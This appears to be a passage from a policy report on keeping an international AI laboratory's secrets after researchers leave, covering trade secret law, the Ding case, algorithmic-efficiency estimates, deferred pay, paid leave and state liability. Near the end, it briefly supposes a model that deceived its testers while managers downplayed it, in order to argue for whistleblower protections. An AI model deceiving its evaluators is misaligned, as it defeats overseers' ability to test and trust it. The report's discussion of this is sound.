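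An experienced researcher can also pick out the two of ten proposed experiments that are worth the computing time. This judgement is tacit knowledge, like Khan's skill with metal components, so a duty of secrecy cannot cover it, even though it may be the main reason her new employer hired her.

Finally, she knows how the laboratory protects itself, such as who holds each part of the weights or which checks the guards tend to skip. The laboratory could make some of this knowledge useless by changing its procedures, and the same was true of what Iraq could have learned from its own IAEA inspector.

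### Where secrets end and skill begins

National courts have long had to separate an employer's secrets from an employee's own skill. Under the European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive gives employers no ground for limiting a worker's use of anything else, including experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of the job.

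An unpublished method for making training cheaper would meet all three conditions if the laboratory guarded it properly. A record of failed experiments probably would too, since a competitor would pay to avoid repeating them. A technique for removing a model's safeguards is more doubtful, because the laboratory's strong reason for hiding it would be its danger rather than its commercial value. A laboratory founded for safety therefore could not rely on trade secret law alone.

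The directive has one advantage over the UN and IAEA regulations, because it restricts unauthorised use as well as disclosure, whether or not the user gains personally. A researcher who applied a secret recipe at her new institute without revealing its source could be liable. But the directive allows independent discovery, so she could argue that the institute had found the recipe itself. The directive also applies only within the EU and a few associated countries, and of Forethought's nine founding members, only Germany and the Netherlands belong to the EU.

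The English Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). Fowler had been the sales manager of a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He left to set up a competing business, and several colleagues joined him. They knew the customers' names and addresses, the delivery routes, what each customer usually bought and the prices. The company sued them for using this information, but it lost.

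Fowler's contract did not restrict what he could do after he left. The court held that a former employee in that situation has to protect only trade secrets and equally sensitive information, such as a secret chemical formula. A serving employee's duty is wider. To decide whether a former employee must protect a piece of information, a court should consider the nature of the job and of the information, whether the employer stressed that it was confidential, and whether it is easy to separate from what the employee is free to use.

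Separability is the most useful of these tests for AI research. The settings for a training run are easy to separate from the rest of what a researcher knows, so a court could forbid her to use them and she could still do her job. Her sense that a certain kind of experiment rarely works is harder to separate, because it combines the laboratory's failures with what she read in journals and learned at university.

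A secret can turn into a skill as a researcher forgets the details. In the month she leaves the laboratory, she may remember that a particular run failed after a particular change, and she can keep that fact to herself. Three years later she may only feel uneasy about changes of that kind, and she could not then separate the secret from her own judgement.

A joint laboratory could protect more information than the law did in Fowler's case by listing it in its contracts. The contracts would have to describe the information well enough for a judge to tell whether a former researcher had used it. A promise never to benefit from anything learned at the laboratory would in effect forbid the researcher to work in AI, and many courts would be reluctant to enforce it.

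### The case against Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google in the United States, shows how useful copied files are as evidence. Google hired him in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the computing systems that train its AI models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. The expanded indictment covered more than 1,000 files, and the jury saw evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

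By then Ding had founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in November 2023: "We have experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform". According to the document, Zhisuan only had to replicate the platform, upgrade it and adapt it to China.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he stole the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge let the theft counts stand but threw out all seven espionage counts, because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew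 that he would benefit the Chinese government.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

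The theft charges were open to argument even with the files in evidence. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the defence relied largely on the claim that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. If Ding had copied nothing and made the same boast to investors, prosecutors would have had a much harder task, because they would have had to identify the secrets he remembered and show that he had disclosed or used them. Any engineer might mention experience with a former employer's system in a job application.

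One case is not enough to establish how prosecutors usually prove such thefts, but Dutch prosecutors also relied on documents when they prosecuted Khan. Ding's uploads continued for almost a year, so records of copying are of limited use unless someone checks them promptly.

The espionage counts failed after the judge looked at what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. According to Mint, he applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme later in 2023. A returning researcher who took files for her own use before her home government recruited her might escape an espionage charge for the same reason. An international organisation's secrecy rule avoids this difficulty if, like the OPCW's Policy, it treats any unauthorised disclosure as a breach regardless of intent.

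### How fast does the knowledge age?

Much of what the researcher remembers will lose its value as AI methods improve. One measure of this improvement is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly it rises. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model, and then related that score to computing power:

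C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability score, F is the computing power used to train it, k measures how much extra computing power raises the score, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with exp(Δb/k) times less computing power. Ho and colleagues put k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6.

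They call the estimate highly uncertain, mainly because k is hard to measure. They calculated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and the results ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. The central estimates were 5-fold and 4-fold a year for the two older generations and 20-fold for the third. They distrusted the third figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, their central estimate was 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. These figures probably also include the effect of better training data, which a researcher could not memorise and take home.

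A range of 3 to 6 times a year is therefore reasonable only as an assumption for a worked example. The table shows how much computing power exclusive methods would save whoever had them, and includes the extremes of the estimate for comparison.

| Improvement per year | Four months of exclusive methods | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 3 | 243 |
| 6 times | 1.8 | 6 | 7,776 |
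| 50 times | 3.7 | 50 | More than 300 million |

Suppose the researcher's new institute has 10,000 chips. If she brings it methods that are four months ahead of what everyone else knows, it can do work that would otherwise take about 14,000 to 18,000 chips. With methods a year ahead, it could do work that would otherwise take 30,000 to 60,000.

Five years later, at the same rates, the best methods will need between 1/243 and 1/7,776 of the computing power that her old ones needed. Her recipe will then be of little use to an institute that has kept up with the field. A five-year secrecy agreement like the OPCW's would outlast most of what it protected. Khan's centrifuge designs, by contrast, were still useful after ten years. (The last row of the table is a warning against taking any five-year figure too literally.)

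The value of a departing researcher's knowledge depends on how long the laboratory's methods stay exclusive, which is hard to measure. One rough proxy is the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since the previous October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

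Comparisons between individual models are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capability index, while Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But the plausible ranges are 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 could be the more capable model. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the true lag were eight months, the exclusive methods would be equivalent to having about 2.1 to 3.3 times the computing power.

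The proxy has a more basic flaw, because a model can lag for reasons unrelated to its developers' methods. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored only two points lower than GPT-5, a closed model from the previous August, though Epoch AI estimates that it used less than a tenth as much computing power. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but if it is roughly right, the makers of the open model lacked chips more than they lacked methods. Open developers may also have trained their models on the answers of closed ones, which would let them catch up without learning how the originals were built. A method could then stay secret long after open models had matched its results.

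The idea that secrets age quickly also depends on outsiders continuing to make progress. MAGIC would stop advanced AI development everywhere else, and the members of Forethought's project would stop training frontier models outside it. Suppose the joint laboratory is one year ahead when the researcher leaves, and its methods improved sixfold in that year. If outside methods improve by only 1.5 times a year, outsiders will need almost four and a half years to close the gap. A five-year duty would then be about the right length.

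The secrets would also be more dangerous in that world. *Taking control* combines MAGIC with a global cap on computing power. A government that learned a method needing only a sixth of the usual computing power could stay under the cap and still train a model the cap was meant to prevent. Forethought considers a more extreme case, in which algorithmic efficiency improves 100,000-fold within a year. At a steady rate, four months of methods known only to the laboratory would then cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 46, and when a researcher left would matter far more than how long she had worked there.

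The laboratory would therefore do better with different time limits for different kinds of secrets. A permanent ban on keeping weights, code or data would not burden a former researcher, because she can leave the files behind. Recipes and experimental results are harder to give up, because she will still remember them in her work. If outsiders are free to compete, keeping them secret for two years might be enough, because the best methods would by then be 9 to 36 times as efficient as hers. Under a moratorium, the laboratory would need a longer term, or one that ended only when somebody else published an equivalent method. The duty to protect security arrangements could end when the laboratory had replaced them.

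## What could make a returning AI researcher keep the duty?

Suppose a researcher works for four years at a joint AI laboratory. Her home state then withdraws from the treaty that created the laboratory, and she goes home to join the state's national AI programme. She takes no files, but she remembers several training recipes and many experiments that failed. She has promised not to disclose or use them.

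Whether anyone can hold her to that promise depends largely on her government. A cooperative government may have left because of the cost and may still want good relations with the members. An indifferent one lets the programme hire whom it likes and asks no questions. A hostile one left to build its own advanced AI and wants what she knows.

### A duty to prosecute after withdrawal

The members could copy Euratom's Article 194, which obliges a state to prosecute at another member's request. The general law of treaties does not clearly preserve the duty of secrecy after a state withdraws, so they would have to add that it continues for everyone who worked at the laboratory while their state was a member. They should also require each state to make disclosure a crime before its citizens start work, so that a departing state would have to repeal the law openly. The offence would need to cover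 telling one's own government, which British law allows.

A cooperative state might well prosecute under such a clause if somebody reported the leak. In an indifferent state, prosecutors would have a suitable law but little reason to pursue a complaint from an organisation their country had just left. A hostile state could repeal the law or ignore it, and its own officials would be the main witnesses. The researcher would then risk arrest only when she travelled abroad.

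### Holding back pay and pension

The laboratory can withhold money without any government's help, but it would have little to withhold if it paid researchers like international officials. ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* sets net base pay for an official at P-5, a senior grade, at $103,165 to $126,441 a year in 2026, before any cost-of-living adjustment.

AI companies pay far more. *OpenAI salaries revealed* (Dagens) reports base pay from US federal filings, and *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much* (Wilkins) repeats the Wall Street Journal's figure for OpenAI's stock awards. For China, *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the pay of elite specialists. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (华尔街见闻), a Chinese article on the competition for AI staff, gives the pay of ordinary researchers.

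| Who | Reported pay per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UN official, P-5 | $103,165–126,441, net base pay | ICSC |
| OpenAI research scientist | $245,000–685,000, base pay only | Dagens |
| Average OpenAI employee, 2025 | $1.5 million in stock, on top of salary | Wilkins |
| Ordinary AI researcher at a large Chinese company | 2–3 million yuan (about $280,000–420,000) | 华尔街见闻 |
| Elite specialist in China | Up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) | ChinaTechNews |

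The company figures are before tax, so the real gap is somewhat smaller. A national programme may also pay less than these companies, though it competes with them for the same people.

The pension is no better as a restraint. UN staff pay 7.9% of their pensionable remuneration, a notional salary well above net pay, into the United Nations Joint Staff Pension Fund. The employer pays 15.8%, according to UNJSPF's *Pension Townhall Essentials for Participants* (2026). Under the fund's regulations (UNJSPF, 2025), somebody who leaves after less than five years gets back only her own contributions. At the rates in ICSC's *Pensionable remuneration for staff in the Professional and higher categories*, somebody who spent four years at P-5, starting at the bottom of the grade and rising one step a year, would get back about $79,000. She would forfeit the roughly $157,000 her employer had paid in, whether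 or not she kept any secrets.

After five years she would qualify for a pension from retirement age, which would give her more to lose. The laboratory could not cancel the pension, because the pension fund has its own rules, but an organisation can delay the paperwork. In the UN Dispute Tribunal case *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), a former official contested a fine of 12 months' net base salary and a demand for $63.6 million in lost funds. The UN had also refused to send the pension fund notice of his departure until he paid. The tribunal cut the loss attributable to him to $58.8 million but rejected the rest of his case, according to the United Nations summary. Because that case was about money, a laboratory could use the same method only if it could put a price on a leaked recipe and prove that she had leaked it.

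The laboratory could instead set up its own fund and pay her some years after she leaves, on condition that she has kept her promise. To see how much the fund would need, suppose that she cares only about money. Let B be the extra money she would get for talking and p the chance that the laboratory could prove it. The withheld sum W deters her only if she expects to lose more than she gains:

W > B / p

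In China, 20 million yuan a year is about $2.4 million more than the 3 million yuan that a well-paid ordinary researcher earns. That difference is the highest temptation in the table, which also includes two smaller ones.

| Extra money for talking | Breach certain to be proved | Even chance | One chance in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
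| $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $4.8 million | $24 million |

Her own pension contributions would not cover even the smallest sum here. Losing her whole net base pay for four years, about $424,000, would not outweigh the $500,000 she could earn by talking, even if the laboratory were certain to catch her. If she passed on a recipe from memory, the chance of catching her would probably be lower than one in ten.

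A well-funded laboratory could afford a deferred bonus large enough to matter in ordinary cases. If it had 1,000 researchers on four-year contracts, about 250 would leave each year, and a bonus of $1 million each would cost $250 million a year. A bonus of that size might stop a researcher from trading a secret for a slightly better job in an indifferent state. A cooperative state could make the threat of losing the bonus more credible by helping the laboratory prove a breach.

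A hostile state can repay what she loses. 华尔街见闻 reports that one complete experiment in training a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even 100 million (about $14 million). If her advice saved the state's programme two experiments at the higher price, the state could reimburse even a forfeited $24 million and still save money.

People also change jobs for reasons other than money. Google reportedly spent $2.7 billion to rehire Noam Shazeer from his start-up, but within two years he left his post as co-lead of its Gemini model for OpenAI, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) puts the sum at more than $2 billion and says the deal also brought in part of his team. Google was not paying him to keep secrets, so his departure shows only that a very large payment may fail to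 keep someone in a job. A researcher who wants to serve her country may be just as hard to hold with money.

### Paid leave between jobs

AI knowledge loses value quickly when outsiders are free to compete, so the laboratory could pay the researcher to stay out of the field for a while. Al-Sibai, in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*, relays a Business Insider report that Google DeepMind does this in Britain, paying some staff for six months after they resign, and in fewer cases for a year, while they may not work for competitors. One former employee called a year "forever in AI" and complained that no one wants to hire a person who can't start sooner.

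That complaint is also the best argument for the practice. Suppose the researcher leaves with methods one year ahead of those outside, which improve threefold to sixfold a year. On her last day, her knowledge would help a new employer as much as multiplying its computing power by three to six. After six months of leave the multiple would be 1.7 to 2.4, and after a year the advantage would be gone. Under a moratorium, outside methods might improve only 1.5-fold a year, and a sixfold advantage would still be fourfold after a year's leave.

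International institutions already restrict what people do after they leave. The *Conditions of Employment for Staff of the European Central Bank* require some departing staff to avoid work that could conflict with the bank's interests during a cooling-off period. Article 36a, as given in Polish in the ECB's *Zmiany zasad etyki zawodowej EBC* (2016), provides benefits for those who cannot take a job because of this rule and remain unemployed. This costs less than paying everybody, but a benefit that people get only when they cannot find suitable work gives them less reason to keep the duty than a salary would.

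A salary also keeps the researcher under staff rules. While she is on paid leave before her contract ends, the laboratory can suspend her pay or dismiss her, and she is still banned from taking instructions from a government. This arrangement would cover the months when what she remembers is most valuable, but the treaty would have to let her stay on the payroll after her country withdraws.

A year of paid leave after every four years of work adds a quarter to the payroll. The researcher also falls behind during that year, because the field moves fast. Al-Sibai reports that De Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now works at Microsoft, advised people not to sign non-compete agreements.

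A cooperative government would tell its programme to wait to hire the researcher until her paid leave was over. An indifferent government would probably not object to her taking the leave, since the laboratory would be paying for it. If the government is hostile, the leave can stop her from taking the job but not from answering questions informally. The laboratory could ask her to spend the year in the host state, but it could not force her to.

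### Limiting what she knows

Limits on what a researcher can see take effect while she is still at the laboratory, so they do not depend on her government's goodwill after she leaves. If she worked on training data and never learned how the model's parts fit together, no court order, bribe or threat can make her reveal how they do. The limits also protect her, because a government that knows how the laboratory divides its work has less reason to press her about the parts she didn't work on.

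Employers pay most for people who have seen the whole process. A headhunter quoted by 华尔街见闻 thought that only about 200 people in China could lead a large training run from the start. The article credits Zhou Chang, who had worked on such training at Alibaba, with helping ByteDance quickly achieve a breakthrough in models that handle images and video. ByteDance also had many other researchers and a great deal of computing power, so it is uncertain how much he contributed. But if a few people matter this much, the laboratory can reduce its risk considerably by letting only a small group know the complete training process.

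When a member state announces that it is leaving, the laboratory could also move that state's nationals to open research for the notice period, so that what they know is already going out of date when they return home. Ninety days' notice, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be rather short for this. A year would be more useful, although a hostile state could tell its researchers to learn all they could before it gave notice.

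Limiting access does little to protect knowledge of failed experiments. The laboratory has to tell more people what failed, because colleagues who don't know will repeat the experiments, and each repetition may cost millions. Knowledge of what failed is also some of the most useful that a researcher can take home.

### Letting her stay

The laboratory could try to persuade the host state to offer the researcher residence, so that she need not go home. Nobody could require her to accept. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict that right only by law and where necessary for aims such as national security or public order. It may not arbitrarily deprive people of the right to enter their own country.

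The host state cannot easily use the national security exception to stop the researcher from leaving. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, gave a very similar example in a 1999 general comment, saying that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. The same rule helps her if she visits her parents and her own government tries to keep her there for what she knows, though a hostile government might keep her anyway.

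The offer would need to cover her family and let her work. Residence in the United States would not have helped Hamza, the Iraqi nuclear scientist, because his family at home faced punishment if he stayed away. The offer would also have to hold if immigration policy changed. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for new applications for the H-1B visa, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. OpenAI still hired more than 60 people from overseas in the following quarter, Dagens reports, but a researcher leaving a job on an international salary could hardly pay the fee herself.

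Residence abroad is most useful to a researcher who fears her government. It is less useful to one from a cooperative state, who can safely go home, or to one who shares her hostile government's aims and will want to go home.

The other members may dislike the offer too. A state that sends its best people to a joint laboratory expects most of them to return with better skills, as Chinese physicists did from Dubna. If many settle in the host state instead, its companies will hire them and gain the same knowledge that the laboratory wanted to keep from the researchers' home states. The duty therefore has to apply equally to a researcher who joins a private company in the host state.

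### Making the home state answerable

These measures all apply to the researcher, but her government gains most from what she knows. The treaty could forbid a state to seek the laboratory's secrets through its citizens or use what they reveal, and make it pay compensation if it did. The Almelo treaty set a precedent by barring Urenco's partner governments from using shared information outside the project. A clause for the AI laboratory should cover government-funded research institutes and continue to bind a state after it withdraws.

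A breach would be hard to prove, because the national programme could say that it had found the method itself. The treaty could borrow from the American law on chemical inspections, under which the government must disprove a company's claim once the company has produced enough evidence. If a returning researcher joined the programme and a similar method appeared there within, say, a year, the state would have to show where the method came from. Dated laboratory notebooks would usually settle the matter, but some governments would refuse to open them to outsiders for reasons unrelated to theft.

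Members could also deposit money when they join. An independent body would hold the deposit outside the home state and refund it a few years after the member withdraws if nobody had proved a breach. To set the amount, suppose the programme has 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. Methods four months ahead would be worth as much as another 4,000 to 8,000 chips, or $120–240 million, and methods a year ahead as much as another 20,000 to 50,000 chips, or $600 million to $1.5 billion. These sums are too high for one researcher, who knows only some of the methods and whose advantage soon fades, but too low for ten who return together.

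A deposit might work best on an indifferent government, because its finance ministry would have a reason to ask what the AI programme was doing. A hostile government might decide that the secrets were worth more than the money. The deposit would also give it a reason not to join, and might do the same for some honest governments that cannot spare several hundred million dollars.

| Means | Cooperative home state | Indifferent home state | Hostile home state |
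|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prosecute | Useful if somebody reports the leak | A law that prosecutors rarely use | Repealed or ignored |
| Pay held back | Deters small temptations | Deters small temptations | The state repays her |
| Paid leave | The secrets age before she starts work | The same, if she observes it | Delays the job, not the conversation |
| Limits on access | Reduce what she can reveal | Reduce what she can reveal | Reduce what she can reveal |
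| Residence | Seldom needed | Gives her another choice | Helps if she wants to stay and her family is safe |
| Liability of the state | The government restrains its own programme | A deposit gives it a reason to care | Puts a price on the secrets |

### What strict secrecy costs the laboratory

The strictest combination of these measures would also discourage good people from applying. DeepMind offers some evidence. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks where researchers work. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hires for research and advanced engineering fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% by 2025–26. Worldwide, the number of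 such people it hired for each one who left fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026.

Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. But current and former staff told Nolan about better offers from rivals, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public. Others disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. Anthropic does not publish its training recipes either, yet in 2025 it hired 22 people for each one who left, so secrecy alone evidently does not keep researchers away. Secrecy probably matters more for a laboratory that pays P-5 salaries, since the freedom to publish is one of the few advantages it could offer.

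Secrecy can also set colleagues against each other. If the laboratory moves one country's nationals away from sensitive work because their government may withdraw, those researchers will know why. Researchers from other wavering states may then share less, or go home early while they still have something valuable to offer. A rule based on each person's job would be fairer than one based on nationality, but it would protect the laboratory less here, because the danger comes from one particular government.

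The harm to safety could be greater still, for example if the researcher learns that a model deceived its testers and that her managers played this down. The Douma case showed that a former inspector can be left with no safe way to report a specific concern. Some of DeepMind's British contracts forbid staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that one engineer, Sofia Liguori, made the clause public in October 2026 after resigning over military work. Current staff then protested that it could stop them from warning people about the risks of AI. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, one employee argued that the public often has no other way to find out about harms.

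Google replied that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It removed the lifetime part from contracts for new staff but not from existing contracts. British law also voids a contract term insofar as it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, for instance about a crime or a danger to health and safety.

A joint laboratory with the usual immunity from national courts might escape that law. The treaty would therefore need its own exception, stating that present and former staff do not breach the duty by reporting dangers, with technical details if necessary, to a body independent of the laboratory's managers. Such reports would create some risk of leaks, particularly if that body included officials from every member state, so a small panel with its own secrecy duty would be safer.

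### Is a duty worth having if nobody can enforce it?

The dispute at DeepMind also suggests that people may keep a promise even if they doubt a court would enforce it. One employee doubted that the lifetime clause was enforceable but feared it would still silence colleagues. That silence would help protect a training recipe, but it would be harmful if it hid a safety problem.

Many leaks are probably careless. 华尔街见闻 reports that some researchers describe their team's methods to a rival while still interviewing for a job there, and calls interviews the most frequent route for leaks of technical details. Someone who wants to impress an interviewer may not think of this as betraying a secret. A researcher has a reason to stop and think if her duty is clear, she has a list of what it covers, and she is reminded of it on her last day.

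The duty also gives her a reason to refuse questions. If her new manager asks which experiments failed, she can answer that she signed an agreement, which is easier than implying that she does not trust him. Without the duty, refusing would look like disloyalty to her new colleagues. If her home state is cooperative or indifferent, he may well stop asking.

Finally, the duty makes it clear that a disclosure is a breach. Without the duty, a home state that used the laboratory's recipes could say that its citizen had merely shared her experience. A breach gives the other members grounds to withhold her bonus, refuse to hire her again or keep the state's deposit. They can also take the breach into account if the state later asks to rejoin.

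None of this would hinder a determined state much. It can order the researcher to talk, reward her for talking or threaten her family. It can also let her choose experiments without asking for her reasons, so that she uses the secrets without telling anyone. If 20 of its citizens return from different parts of the laboratory, it can combine much of the information that the access limits kept separate. The evidence would be in the state's own offices.

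If only conscientious researchers keep the duty, it may even favour such a state. The state's former researchers tell it what they learned while those from other members keep quiet, so it learns more from the laboratory than members that respect the rules. Those members lose even more if they show foreign researchers more because they trust the promise. When they decide which projects a researcher may join, they would be wiser to assume that a hostile government could learn whatever she remembers.
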